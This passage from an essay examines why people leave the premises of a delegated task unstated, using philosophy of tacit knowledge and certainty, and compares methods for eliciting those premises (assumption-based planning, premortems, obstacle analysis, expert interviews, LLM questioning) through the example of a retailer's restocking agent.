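Some assumptions are so basic that stating them sounds mad. In his last notebooks, published as *On Certainty*, Wittgenstein compares certain things we never doubt to hinges on which all our questioning turns. A door can turn only if its hinges stay put. Moyal-Sharrock and Pritchard, in *Wittgenstein on Knowledge and Certainty* (2024), treat this remark as central to *On Certainty*. Wittgenstein adds that leaving certain things undoubted is part of what investigating is, and not merely a result of lacking the time to investigate everything.

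Moyal-Sharrock (2003), in *Logic in Action*, sorts the hinges into four groups: those about language or arithmetic ("2 + 2 = 4"), personal ones ("I have never been on the moon"), ones local to a community at some period ("trains normally arrive in a railway station"), and universal ones ("the earth exists"). Hardly anyone learns the universal ones by hearing them. Children learn to fetch books and sit in armchairs, rather than learning that these things exist.

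We can still find out what our hinges are. Wright (2004), in *Hinge Propositions and the Serenity Prayer*, quotes Wittgenstein's remark that he can discover them afterwards, like the axis around which a body turns. But they are difficult to state at the time. Moyal-Sharrock describes handing a token to a cloakroom attendant and announcing, "This is a token." The attendant would be puzzled, because he needs the number on the token, and the announcement suggests there was some doubt that it was a token. Moyal-Sharrock concludes that a hinge works only in what people do. The same words can be informative in other circumstances, but then they no longer express the hinge.

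In the introduction to their joint book, Pritchard and Moyal-Sharrock say they disagree about whether these hinge certainties are propositions. If they are a way of acting, a list of sentences would not contain them. More important here, Moyal-Sharrock allows that people can sensibly state a hinge when they are teaching a child or a foreign speaker. An AI agent in its first week may be closer to the foreign speaker than to the attendant. "Deliver only to buildings that exist" would insult a purchasing clerk, but it could be a sensible instruction for software that accepts anything typed into an address field.

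Local hinges can also become unreliable. One of Moyal-Sharrock's examples from *On Certainty* is "it is impossible to get to the moon". Wittgenstein died in 1951, and people landed on the moon in 1969. A retailer might have relied for decades on every sale in its figures being to a person. Nobody would have written this down, and it would have stopped being safe to rely on once customers began sending software to shop for them.

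### Does it matter that the explaining never ends?

Charles Travis, an ally of Searle, also holds that the meaning of a sentence leaves much open, though not everyone accepts this. He asks whether "this kettle is black" would be true of an aluminium kettle covered in soot, or of a cast-iron one glowing from the heat. He also describes a man called Smith who, after eight weeks of dieting, weighs himself naked before breakfast and sees 80 kg. A friend at work can truthfully say "Smith weighs 80 kg". At the same moment Smith, in a heavy overcoat and full of lunch, is about to step into a lift that can take only 80 kg more. Someone who says "Smith weighs 80 kg" there says something false, and the error could be fatal.

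Cappelen and Lepore, in *Radical and Moderate Pragmatics*, answer that "Smith weighs 80 kg" is true if and only if Smith weighs 80 kg. Anyone who thinks the words are false at the lift will also think that Smith doesn't weigh 80 kg at the lift. Cappelen and Lepore know of no case in which the two judgements differ, so they see no evidence that the sentence's truth conditions change.

Many philosophers regard "steel isn't strong enough" as incomplete until someone adds "to support the roof". Cappelen and Lepore reply that the longer sentence doesn't specify for how long, or at what temperature, and that however much we add, someone can still ask "but would it be true if…?" Since their opponents Searle and Travis agree that people do say true things, Cappelen and Lepore conclude that a sentence can leave questions unanswered and still be true under definite conditions. Bach (2006), in *The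 Excluded Middle*, objects that they overlook a third view, on which a sentence can have a fixed meaning that isn't a complete statement.

Cappelen and Lepore's account of meaning, which may well be right, gives the manager very little help in recording premises. It tells the manager that "The supplier is trading normally" is true if and only if the supplier is trading normally. The agent needs to know whether that covers a supplier who has begun to deliver two days late and no longer answers the phone on Fridays. A record of premises has to tell the agent how to check them, which Cappelen and Lepore say a theory of meaning doesn't have to do.

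Their point about unanswered questions is more useful. If no description can answer every possible question, a record is not defective merely because it leaves some open. Wittgenstein had made a practical version of this point in *Philosophical Investigations*. Someone explains "Moses" as the man who led the Israelites out of Egypt, and a listener could go on to ask what "Egypt" means, and so on down to words like "red". The explanation still works if nobody answers these questions, because it only has to prevent a misunderstanding that would otherwise occur, "not every one that I can imagine". Wittgenstein likewise says that a signpost is in order if it serves its purpose in normal circumstances.

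Suppose the bare line about recalls would mislead the agent in 40 of every 1,000 cases where some safety notice exists. Adding a definition cuts this to 5, and adding a sentence about foreign notices cuts it to 1. By Searle's argument, that last sentence also rests on something unstated. But the retailer cares about how often this will cause errors, and we can't infer that from the argument. B(R) can stay non-empty however many sentences the retailer adds, while the damage it causes shrinks to almost nothing.

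The good-enough answer depends on knowing which misunderstandings would occur. A manager who has worked with the same clerk for years has a fair idea of what the clerk will get wrong. With a new agent, human or not, the manager has to guess, and may write three lines to prevent a mistake the agent would never have made.

### Knowing more than one can tell

The regress makes every record incomplete, but a person could still state any one of the missing assumptions. To find premises that people can't state, we have to look at what they know. Wittgenstein compares three things a person can know: how high Mont Blanc is, how people use the word "game", and how a clarinet sounds. He suggests that anyone surprised that a person can know something without being able to say it is thinking of a case like the mountain's height, not the clarinet's sound.

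Michael Polanyi's claim that we know more than we can tell began from a similar case. We can pick out a familiar face among a million others, yet we usually can't say how. Polanyi also discussed cycling, where someone can say how it works and it doesn't help. A cyclist who starts to tip over should steer into a curve on the side of the fall, and the radius r of the curve depends on the speed v and the angle of imbalance α:

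r ∝ v²/α

To stay balanced, a cyclist must steer a curve with four times the radius if the speed doubles, or half the radius if the angle of imbalance doubles instead. No human rides by this formula, though Collins thinks a robot with faster reactions might. So whether a statement is usable depends on who reads it, and a premise may be unarticulable for one agent but not for another.

Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to what keeps people from making it explicit.

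| Kind | What keeps people from stating it | Example from the restocking grant |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | Someone keeps a secret, or doesn't realize what the other person needs to hear | One supplier always ships late in August |
| Somatic | The skill depends on how human bodies and brains work, and its owner can't observe the workings | The buyer spots an odd week in a column of figures |
| Collective | The standard belongs to a group, and people pick it up by taking part | The buyer knows how much surplus stock the trade would think careless |

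Relational knowledge is the easiest to explain and collective knowledge the hardest. Collins thinks somatic knowledge could in principle be made explicit, though perhaps by a scientist rather than by the person who has it. Skilled typists slow down when they pay attention to the keys, but a machine can type from a printed page without this problem. Collins's example of collective knowledge is a master baker. A machine can take over much of the baker's work, but it can't judge how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable. A martial artist could win by hitting the opponent with a baseball bat, but the group's standards make this the wrong move.

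A buyer's sense that an order "looks wrong" resembles several reports in Gourlay's *‘Tacit knowledge’*, a review of how researchers have used the term. A lime kiln operator left an interview because the kiln "doesn't sound right", and when pressed could say only "I just know." A nurse felt that something was wrong with a patient after surgery, although the vital signs did not alarm the doctor. The patient later died of complications.

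Collins says that the three kinds usually occur together and feel alike to the person who has them, so the buyer's "looks wrong" is probably a mixture. Part of it may be the August delays, which the buyer would mention if anyone asked. Another part is recognizing a pattern, as we recognize a face. The rest is a feel for what the trade now considers a sensible order, and a rule written to capture it this year might be out of date by next year. A manager who accepts "I just know" and asks nothing further will miss the part the buyer could easily have stated.

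The feeling may also be mistaken. Gourlay notes that the report about the kiln doesn't establish whether anything was wrong with it, and that tacit knowledge sometimes includes naive and wrong theories. People also have more reason to retell the story of the nurse who was right than the stories of the many who worried needlessly. "The order looks right to the buyer" is therefore a weak premise for a grant of authority, though it gives the agent a good reason to ask.

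### What experts leave out

Collins's best-known evidence comes from visits in the 1970s to six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build the TEA laser, a new type of gas laser that American laboratories had already built. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, no scientist succeeded using written sources alone, and everyone who copied the laser had learned something crucial through personal contact. Even a scientist who had built one working laser found it surprisingly hard to build a second.

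One of the missing pieces was the length of an electrical lead at the top of the device. The lead had to be short, but the early builders didn't necessarily know this. They copied existing designs, which had short leads. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that this can hardly be tacit knowledge, since nobody seems to have known it. The objection is fair, but people can rely on a premise without knowing it. The builders depended on the short lead either way, just as a retailer may depend on a habit that a former buyer started for reasons nobody remembers.

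The same thing happened later with sapphires. A Russian group was the first to confirm a theory about measuring their quality, and Western scientists who couldn't repeat the experiment dismissed the result. When the Russians came to Britain and demonstrated it, according to Gourlay, they discovered that they didn't fully understand their own apparatus. It took both teams a good deal of work to see that the thread suspending the sapphire and the way the experimenters prepared it both mattered.

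In both cases the missing item turned out to be easy to write down, as in "Keep the top lead short." Collins later judged that much of what the laser builders lacked was relational, so the study is strong evidence that experts leave things out but weak evidence that they can't express them.

Psychologists have found that people can also be wrong about their own reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but none of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the interviewer suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices with a plausible theory instead of observing what went on in their minds. Ben Newell and David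 Shanks objected in 2014 that the shoppers may have compared the pairs from left to right and favoured the latest one they saw. If so, they were right to deny that position itself had swayed them.

Even with that objection, the study gives reason to be wary of confident answers. A buyer might say that an order looks wrong when it is 30 per cent above average, and the manager might record this rule even though the buyer may never have used it. The manager could check by applying the rule to last year's orders and seeing whether it picks out the ones the buyer questioned.

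Richard Clark, Carla Pugh and colleagues (2012) asked trauma surgeons to describe an emergency procedure for placing a shunt in the main artery of the thigh. Those who described it without help left out nearly 70 per cent of the necessary decision steps, the points where a surgeon has to choose what to do.

Maura Sullivan, Kenneth Yates and colleagues (2014) filmed three expert surgeons teaching how to open an emergency airway through the neck. They compared the lessons with a list of 46 steps compiled from detailed interviews with these three surgeons and three others. On average, the surgeons who taught the lessons omitted 10 of 14 items of clinical knowledge, 14 of 27 actions and 3.6 of 5 decisions. In an interview, the same surgeons gave 44 per cent of the steps unprompted and 66 per cent after questioning.

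The decision steps are the most like premises, because they depend on the situation. The studies are small and cover only one profession, and a teacher may skip a step because the students already know it. They measure how much experts leave tacit, but they can't measure how much is unarticulable, because the list included only steps that at least one of the six surgeons had put into words.

### Impossible to state, or only expensive?

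Some philosophers deny that skill is a separate kind of knowledge. In *Knowing How*, Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson (2001) argue that knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing a fact about some way of riding, namely that it is a way for you to ride. They add that you must grasp this fact in a practical manner, since a person could watch a cyclist, know that *this* is a way to ride, and still be unable to do it.

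If Stanley and Williamson are right, there is always a true proposition behind the buyer's skill. But their theory is about what knowledge is, and it doesn't imply that the buyer can put that proposition into a usable sentence. The buyer may be able to express it only by pointing at a chart and saying "an ordinary week looks like this". A record can include the chart, which would help the agent more than silence, but it wouldn't show which features of the chart matter.

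The economists Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray (2000) make a more practical objection in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, arguing that researchers call far too much knowledge tacit. A group may work without looking at a manual because its members have absorbed one. Where no manual exists, the reason may be that writing one isn't worth the effort. Gourlay reports something like an absorbed manual among doctors, who apply their biomedical training without thinking about it but can recall it when a case goes badly.

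Suppose writing down the buyer's knowledge and keeping it up to date would cost $6,000 a year and prevent two bad orders costing $1,500 each. The retailer would spend $6,000 to save $3,000, so the knowledge stays unwritten. If the same document served 200 shops with the same problem, it would save $600,000, enough to justify writing down what had seemed impossible to put into words.

The economists are probably right that people could state most of what a principal leaves out if somebody took the trouble, as with the short lead and the surgeons' missing steps. Their argument is weaker for collective knowledge, because the standard keeps changing after a document records it. It is also weaker where people can state something but the reader can't use the statement, as with the cycling formula.

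The retailer could also use some of the buyer's judgement without putting it into words. It could train a model on several thousand past orders, each marked with whether the buyer approved it, and have the agent stop and ask whenever the model predicts a refusal. Turner (2014) notes in *Introduction*, an essay on Collins's work, that machines can do many of the things that seem mysterious in human skill, but do them differently. A model might match the buyer on ordinary orders by using something the buyer never considers, such as the day of the week.

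The model also wouldn't make the buyer's knowledge explicit in a way that helps the record. Collins counts a task as partly explicit once a machine can do it. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* replies that a robot riding a bicycle doesn't change what a human cyclist knows, and the same is true here. The buyer still can't say what looks wrong, and the manager has numerical weights instead of a premise to check. If the retailer begins supplying hotels, the buyer will understand that an order for 300 kettles is now ordinary, but the model will keep flagging such orders until someone retrains it. The manager won't find the assumption that kettles are for households written down anywhere.

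## Which premises can be made explicit, and by what methods?

An agent could look up all four premises the manager wrote down. The ones the manager left out range from the recall, which is just as easy to state and check, to the buyer's sense that an order looks wrong.

Collins distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge by what keeps people from stating them. To write a useful record, the manager also needs to know whether the agent could check each line.

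| Class of premise | Example from the restocking grant | Can the manager state it? | Could the agent check it? | What remains unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable facts | The sales figures are right | Yes | Yes, against the till receipts | What to do if the receipts are wrong too |
| Expected ranges | Prices are in their usual range | Yes, after choosing the numbers | Yes | Why that range, and when to revise it |
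| Other people's conduct | Nobody else is ordering for the same shelves | Yes, if the manager thinks of the other people | Only if they report what they do | Plans they haven't announced |
| The purpose of the grant | The goods are for the shop's customers to buy | Yes, in general terms | Only by judgement | How to weigh this aim against others |
| Normal background conditions | The warehouse is open, and no product is under recall | Any one of them, but not all | Usually, once the manager has named it | All the other conditions |
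| Judgements made by recognition | This week's sales look ordinary | Mostly by giving examples | Partly, by comparison with past weeks | Which features of the examples matter |
| Shared social norms | The trade wouldn't think this much stock careless | Roughly, and only for a while | Hardly, except by asking someone | Where the limit now lies |

These classes overlap, and the wording of a premise often decides which one it belongs to. "Demand looks ordinary" is a judgement made by recognition, while "this week's sales are within 30 per cent of the same week last year" is an expected range. The agent can check the range, but total sales could fall within it even if one customer had bought half the week's kettles, and the buyer would want to know why that happened.

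Planners, engineers and psychologists have worked out several ways to get people to state what they would otherwise leave out. Each starts from an existing plan, an imagined failure, a goal or a remembered case.

### Assumption-based planning

RAND, an American research institute, developed assumption-based planning to help the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, define an assumption as an assertion about some characteristic of the future that underlies an organization's plans or operations. That is close to a premise. The planner works on a plan that already exists, so the method suits a grant that a manager has already drafted. It has five steps:

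1. List the assumptions behind the plan.
2. Pick out the ones that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if the plan would have to change significantly without it, and vulnerable if some plausible event could make it fail within the period the plan covers.
3. Choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that show a vulnerable assumption is failing.
4. Take shaping actions to help keep the assumption true, such as agreeing a fixed price with the supplier for six months.
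5. Take hedging actions to prepare for its failure, such as opening an account with a second supplier before the shop needs one.

Signposts are particularly useful for premises about other people's conduct. The agent can't directly observe whether a supplier is trading normally, but it can notice when two deliveries in a row arrive more than three days late. The manager can use this measurable fact in place of the premise, but the agent will then miss a supplier that delivers on time until the day it closes.

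The second step depends on how long the plan is meant to last. Dewar and colleagues point out that without a time limit every assumption is vulnerable. A grant with no end date has this problem. If the manager makes it expire after three months, any premise that could not plausibly fail in that time can stay off the list.

The first step is the hardest, because planners have to find assumptions that nobody has written down. Dewar and colleagues suggest looking for statements that reflect a choice and asking what would have to be true of the world for that choice to be right. For example, an army that plans to stress offensive operations has chosen them over defensive ones, presumably for a reason. The planner learns very little from a stated aim of producing the best soldiers, since no army would choose to produce the worst.

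The restocking grant contains two such choices. Reordering at two weeks' supply makes sense only if goods usually arrive within two weeks, which the manager never wrote down. Capping each order at $20,000, but not the total, makes sense only if few orders are placed at once. A manager who asks what keeps the number of orders low is close to discovering the second purchasing agent.

Dewar's 2002 book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, recommends showing the list of assumptions to a newcomer with the caveat "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of." The newcomer may then add something that seemed too obvious to mention. According to Dewar, some of the most critical hidden assumptions are found this way.

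In the Army case, RAND's team read a draft of future doctrine, interviewed its writers and agreed with them on a list of 23 assumptions. The documents stated 15 of these, and the other eight were implicit. Among the sample of assumptions printed in the 1993 report, only the implicit ones arguably counted as important by the report's own definition. The doctrine's writers had recorded true and relevant assumptions, but their plans depended more heavily on unstated ones, such as having long-range weapons at least roughly as good as the enemy's.

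Dewar writes that a typical application turns up "at least one or two" hidden assumptions that are load-bearing and vulnerable. In late 2000, for example, a manufacturing company's plans seemed to assume continued economic growth. The head of planning was surprised when Dewar's team mentioned this assumption, and the market fell before the company had fully considered the possibility of a downturn. These are the developers' own accounts of their successes, with no comparison group. Dewar acknowledges that it is difficult to measure how many surprises the method has prevented, and according to the 1993 report, planners can't know when they have found all the assumptions.

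### The premortem

In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein presented the method to managers in Harvard Business Review (2007). The leader describes the plan and announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each person works alone to write down reasons for the failure, and the team members then read theirs out one at a time. The leader uses the combined list to improve the plan.

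*Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), from EFCOG, a group of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, adds practical details. Participants should imagine a failure so bad that former colleagues avoid each other's eyes in the street. They write down possible causes in silence, for up to 20 minutes, so that the loudest person doesn't steer everyone else. EFCOG also recommends inviting "wild card" members from outside the project.

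For the restocking grant, the manager might ask the buyer, a warehouse supervisor and someone from accounts to imagine that it is six months later and the retailer has just withdrawn the agent's authority after an expensive disaster. The warehouse supervisor would probably mention the repairs.

The best-known figure for the premortem is a 30 per cent improvement, but accounts differ on what improved. In the Harvard Business Review, Klein wrote that Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington had found in 1989 that imagining an event has already happened increases the ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". *The premortem*, a textbook chapter, reports only that people who took the event as certain gave about 30 per cent more reasons than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good. EFCOG, relying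 on Klein's article, restated the result as an increase in the ability to identify risks "by up to 30%".

If somebody lists ten reasons when asked how the grant might fail, and 13 when told that it has failed, but the extra three are a flood, a strike and a meteorite, that person has given 30 per cent more reasons without predicting any better what will go wrong. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington also reported that it made little difference whether they set the event in the past or the future, and that certainty had the larger effect. The leader should therefore say that the plan *has* failed, but the date matters little.

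Later experiments give better support for the method. As *The premortem* describes it, Gallop and Bischoff (2016) gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Each team had 45 minutes to find risks and suggest changes, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. A panel scored the risks for creativity and plausibility without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found significantly more risks that scored above 70 on both. They were also better at naming risks that people had missed in the real project behind the scenario. *How to Catch a Black Swan* (2018), a dissertation on what appears to be the same experiment, reports that the premortem beat brainstorming on three of its tests.

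This is much stronger evidence than the 30 per cent figure, because some of the right answers came from what actually happened rather than from opinion, but it covers only one scenario. In another experiment described in the chapter, Veinott and colleagues (2010) asked 178 students to assess a plan for a flu lockdown. The premortem reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. That could help an overconfident manager, but it doesn't show that the students found the plan's actual weaknesses.

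EFCOG also reported results from the Savannah River Site, a nuclear site in South Carolina, where staff listed 1,232 risks in 39 premortems, an average of 32 each. A session typically took about three hours. Where projects later compiled full risk registers, 313 of the 425 risks in them (74 per cent) came from the premortem. The rest came from later reviews, in which teams went through the project one activity at a time using checklists.

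The 74 per cent is the premortem's share of the risks that either method found. If both methods had missed another 75, nobody would have known, and the premortem's share of the total would have been 63 per cent (313 out of 500). The premortem also came first, so it had the first chance at the obvious risks. Still, 112 is a lot of risks to find afterwards, which suggests that a manager should follow an open question such as "what went wrong?" with a list of topics.

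The premortem works well when someone knows about a problem and hasn't mentioned it. In one of Klein's examples, retold in *The premortem*, a team member who had said nothing until then revealed that the project's software would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. In another, a 90-minute meeting to launch a project had passed without anyone mentioning an upcoming corporate review.

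People may be less forthcoming about their own mistakes. *Problems with Premortems* (2021), a research poster, reports that people doing a premortem tend to blame things outside their control more than their own skill or effort. The manager might therefore think of a bankrupt supplier before their own decision to let two agents buy for the same shelves. A second round limited to the retailer's own decisions might correct for this, but the poster's summary doesn't report a test of this.

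### Obstacle analysis

Software engineers use a more systematic method called obstacle analysis, which Axel van Lamsweerde and Emmanuel Letier set out in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2000). The analyst breaks a goal into subgoals that together guarantee it, supposes that each subgoal has failed, and looks for circumstances that could have caused the failure. The analyst then decides how to handle each one, for example by preventing it, preparing for it or settling for a weaker goal.

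Let G be the goal and Dom everything the analyst has written down about how the relevant part of the world works. A circumstance O is an obstacle to G if two conditions hold:

{O, Dom} ⊨ ¬G

{O, Dom} ⊭ false

The first says that if O happens, the goal fails. The second says that O doesn't contradict what the analyst knows, so it could really happen. A set of obstacles O₁ to Oₙ is complete if ruling all of them out guarantees the goal:

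{¬O₁, …, ¬Oₙ, Dom} ⊨ G

Unlike assumption-based planning and the premortem, obstacle analysis defines when its list is complete. But the list is complete only relative to Dom, much as Reiter's shortcut for the frame problem depended on knowing every way a fact could change.

An analysis of the restocking grant might begin with the goal that each order brings in goods the shop needs and can sell, at a price it is willing to pay.

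| Subgoal | What could make it fail | Premise already in the record | Premise the analysis adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop is running low | A fault doubles the sales figures, or more goods are already on the way | The sales figures are right | Nobody else is ordering for these shelves |
| The goods arrive in time | The supplier fails, or delivery takes three weeks | The supplier is trading normally | Delivery takes less than two weeks |
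| The shop can take them in | The warehouse is full or shut | None | The warehouse is open and has room |
| The shop can sell them | The retailer has dropped the product, or the maker has recalled it | The retailer still sells the product | No product is under recall |
| The price is acceptable | The price has tripled | Prices are in their usual range | None |

The manager has found the recall and the warehouse repairs, and also the delivery time, which nobody mentioned when setting up the grant. The manager is less certain to find the second agent. If Dom, the manager's description of the business, includes "only one agent places orders", a second agent contradicts Dom and fails the second condition, so the analysis would dismiss it as impossible. A false belief about the business can therefore hide an obstacle from an analyst who follows every step correctly.

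Some premises don't appear in the table. The manager could add a subgoal that demand will continue as usual, but the obstacle would be "demand is unusual", and the agent still wouldn't know what to look for. The analysis would identify where the buyer's judgement is needed, but wouldn't put any of it into words. The trade's view of how much surplus is careless has the same problem. Suppose also that the retailer would never knowingly buy from a factory that uses forced labour. An order from such a factory could meet all five subgoals, because nobody wrote down the goal it violates.

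This example may also make the method look more effective than it is, because anyone who has read about the kettle knows to look for a recall. Van Lamsweerde and Letier's demonstration has a similar weakness. They analysed London's computerised ambulance dispatch system after a public inquiry had already explained its 1992 failure. Published work on obstacle analysis tends to demonstrate the method on cases like this, and gives less information about what share of future failures an analyst would catch.

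### The critical decision method

The critical decision method is a way of interviewing experts about judgements they find hard to explain. Klein developed it with Roberta Calderwood and Donald MacGregor (1989), largely from work with fire commanders. Experts who can't describe their skill in general terms can often say a lot about one difficult case.

The interviewer asks the expert to describe an incident in which their skill made a difference, and listens to the whole story. Together they put it on a timeline and mark the moments when the expert made a decision or saw the situation differently. The interviewer then goes back to each moment and asks what the expert noticed, what they expected to happen next and what else they considered. Finally, the interviewer asks hypothetical questions, such as what would have changed if one detail had been different, or what a beginner might have missed.

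The buyer, for example, remembers holding back an order for toasters in March. Asked what prompted a second look, the buyer says that nearly all the week's sales came on Tuesday. The interviewer asks whether the order would have been fine if the same sales had been spread over the week, and the buyer says yes. The manager can now write a premise that the agent can check, "no single day accounts for more than half of the week's sales", and test it on last year's orders in case the buyer's explanation is only a plausible guess.

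Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter (1993) used the method with nurses who cared for premature babies and could often recognise an infection before laboratory tests detected it. The nurses tended to attribute this to intuition. When they talked through particular cases, they named dozens of signs, more than a third of which did not appear in the medical or nursing literature of the time. So judgements made by recognition can be made at least partly explicit, though a beginner can't learn from a list of signs how to weigh them against each other. The surgeons in the airway study likewise described more of the steps once an interviewer questioned them.

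The method's main drawback is that the expert needs a case to talk about. Nobody at the retailer has seen two purchasing agents fill the same shelves, so no interviewer could get the buyer to recall it. The method is also slow, and a retailer is unlikely to spend an afternoon on each grant.

### Questions from a language model

Having a language model ask questions costs almost nothing, so one could interview the principal before every grant. Researchers have mostly tested such interviews on software projects, where a client briefly describes a product and the interviewer has to find out the rest.

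*ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models uncover a client's unstated requirements by asking questions. It uses 101 full descriptions of websites from an existing collection. For each site, annotators wrote a short opening request of the kind a client might make and listed the important details it left out. The model being tested then interviewed GPT-5.1, which played the client and revealed an omitted detail when asked about it. The best of seven models recovered 32 per cent of the omitted details. The models did moderately well on what a site should contain and how users would interact with it, but they recovered almost nothing about its visual style.

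Annotators had put every hidden item in the test into words, so the models' difficulty lay in asking the right question. This applies even to visual style, which a client can easily describe ("dark blue, with large photographs"). Reasoning at length before each question made the interviews more efficient but did not reliably uncover more. The simulated client seems a reasonable stand-in for real users, since its decisions about what to disclose agreed well with theirs in 33 interviews (a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

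A list of topics helps language models as it helped the teams at Savannah River. In *From Chat to Interview*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026) had a model build a tree of concerns from earlier website requirements, with broad aspects at the top, functions such as "search" below them, and details such as "sorting rules" at the bottom. Their interviewer picks the most relevant unexplored detail, asks about it, and updates its priorities after each answer. On the same 101 websites, it recovered up to 33 per cent more hidden requirements than earlier approaches. An increase of that size would raise a recovery rate of 32 per cent to about 43 per cent.

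To save time, the interviewer drops parts of the tree that the client says don't matter. After several refusals under one heading, it asks whether it can skip the rest. This is sensible for websites, but in an interview about the restocking grant, a manager who dismissed two or three questions about other buyers might close the branch that led to the second agent.

Training can improve the questions too. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, used writing tasks that professionals in 25 fields had described in detail. They hid each task's procedure and the specification for the finished document, then trained a small model by rewarding it whenever the answer to one of its questions drew on a hidden sentence. After up to five questions, GPT-4o wrote the document, and another model checked it against the specification. Documents based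 on the trained model's questions met 65 per cent of the specification, compared with 51 per cent when GPT-4o asked the questions itself. But GPT-4o met 40 to 46 per cent in three broad fields without asking anything, so the 65 per cent probably includes much that GPT-4o could have guessed.

Two other results are higher than 32 per cent but measure different things. The interviewing chatbot in *LLMREI* (2025) made about as many common interviewing mistakes as a human and elicited up to 73.7 per cent of all requirements, which is an easier target than the hidden ones alone. In *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (2026), Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues had a model read interview transcripts and suggest needs that nobody had stated. On average, experts in the field thought that 75 per cent of the suggestions could usefully automate something or save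 time. Most of the suggestions would therefore be worth a manager's attention, but the score doesn't measure how many unstated needs the model missed, because 15 good suggestions out of 20 would score 75 per cent whether the project had 15 unstated needs or 150.

The differences between these percentages matter less than who decided what counted as hidden. Annotators chose the hidden requirements for the websites, and in the writing tasks the professionals had written down the information before the researchers concealed it. Both tests therefore measure how well a model uncovers tacit premises that somebody can already state. A model would get no credit for a good question about something the annotators had never considered. Sivakumar and colleagues' experts could at least approve a need that nobody had written down beforehand.

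Stronger models than these are now available, and they may well produce better questions. A manager can also use one for the premortem, by telling it that the retailer has withdrawn the agent's authority and asking for 30 possible reasons. A current model would very likely include recalls and duplicate orders, because its training data describes many businesses where such things went wrong. But it has no information about this retailer's warehouse closing for repairs next week unless somebody supplies it. The manager knows such local facts but is familiar with fewer businesses, so it makes sense for the model to propose general ways to fail and for the manager to say which apply.

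### What a record can hold

Measurable facts and expected ranges are well suited to a record. The manager can state them, the agent can check them before each order, and any of these methods will identify most of them. The remaining work is mostly keeping them up to date, such as by widening the price range in a year of high inflation.

A written record can only partly cover other people's conduct, the purpose of the grant and normal background conditions. The manager can list signposts, or signs that an assumption about someone's conduct is failing, but these help only if the other party leaves evidence in time. A statement of purpose is short and covers cases the manager never imagined. An agent that knows the goods are for sale to the public has a reason to stop when it sees a recall notice, even if the grant doesn't mention recalls, if it makes the connection. The methods help most with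 background conditions, because nearly every condition is easy to state once somebody has raised it. But there is no end to these conditions, so a manager who has worked through a premortem and a checklist should expect to have found only the likelier ones.

Shared social norms and judgements made by recognition can hardly be recorded. An interview can identify some of the signs the buyer uses, and examples can convey a little more, but the agent would be following a simplified version of the buyer's judgement that someone has to keep up to date. The manager can usually do better by recording when to consult the buyer, for example "ask before placing any order more than twice the usual size". The agent can check that condition exactly, but it will still place a strange order of ordinary size without asking.

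## Can a record cover what nobody foresaw, and how long should it be?

Even after a premortem and a checklist, a manager has to decide how to handle premises nobody has thought of and when to stop adding known ones to the record. Economists have studied both problems, mostly in contracts.

### Knowing that something is missing

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, describe someone who has a house built and fails to foresee that city regulations forbid the planned driveway, a mistake the economist Oliver Hart had made with his own house. Before the problem appears, this person doesn't know that the regulations rule out the driveway. Someone who was uncertain about the regulations could call the planning office, but this person doesn't know that they don't know, because the question has never crossed their mind.

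Economists call this condition unawareness. A manager can know that the record omits some premise they are unaware of, but not which one, because a manager who knew they were unaware of second purchasing agents would already have thought of them.

The usual economic model of knowledge has no room for this. It starts with a set Ω of possible states of the world and represents a fact by the set E of states in which it is true. K(E) is the set of states in which a person knows E, U(E) is the set in which they are unaware of E, and ¬ means "all the other states". Dekel and colleagues ask for three things:

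1. U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)). Someone unaware of E doesn't know E, and doesn't know that they don't know it.
2. K(U(E)) = ∅. Nobody ever knows that they are unaware of some particular E.
3. U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)). Someone unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of it.

All three seem right. But the model normally also assumes that people know whatever is true in every state, or K(Ω) = Ω, and then:

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

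The first step uses condition 3, and the second applies condition 1 to U(E). By condition 2, K(U(E)) is empty, so ¬K(U(E)) is all of Ω, which everyone knows. U(E) is therefore empty, so nobody is ever unaware of anything. In the manager's case, "the manager doesn't know they are unaware of second agents" is true in every state. The manager must therefore know it in the model, although a manager who had never thought of second agents couldn't know it.

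The model still fails if we weaken the assumption and require only that people who are aware of a fact know obvious truths about it, such as "if E, then E". Dekel and colleagues prove that a person who is unaware of one thing is then unaware of everything and knows nothing. The model therefore can't describe a manager who overlooked the second agent but knew other things.

They trace the trouble to the states, which serve both as the economist's description of what might happen and as the person's own. They suggest adding states as the person sees them, in which "a second agent is ordering" is neither true nor false. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, developed a generalized model that allows for unawareness among several people. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) criticizes the original result, distinguishing three notions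 of awareness and arguing that the standard model may well be adequate for two of them.

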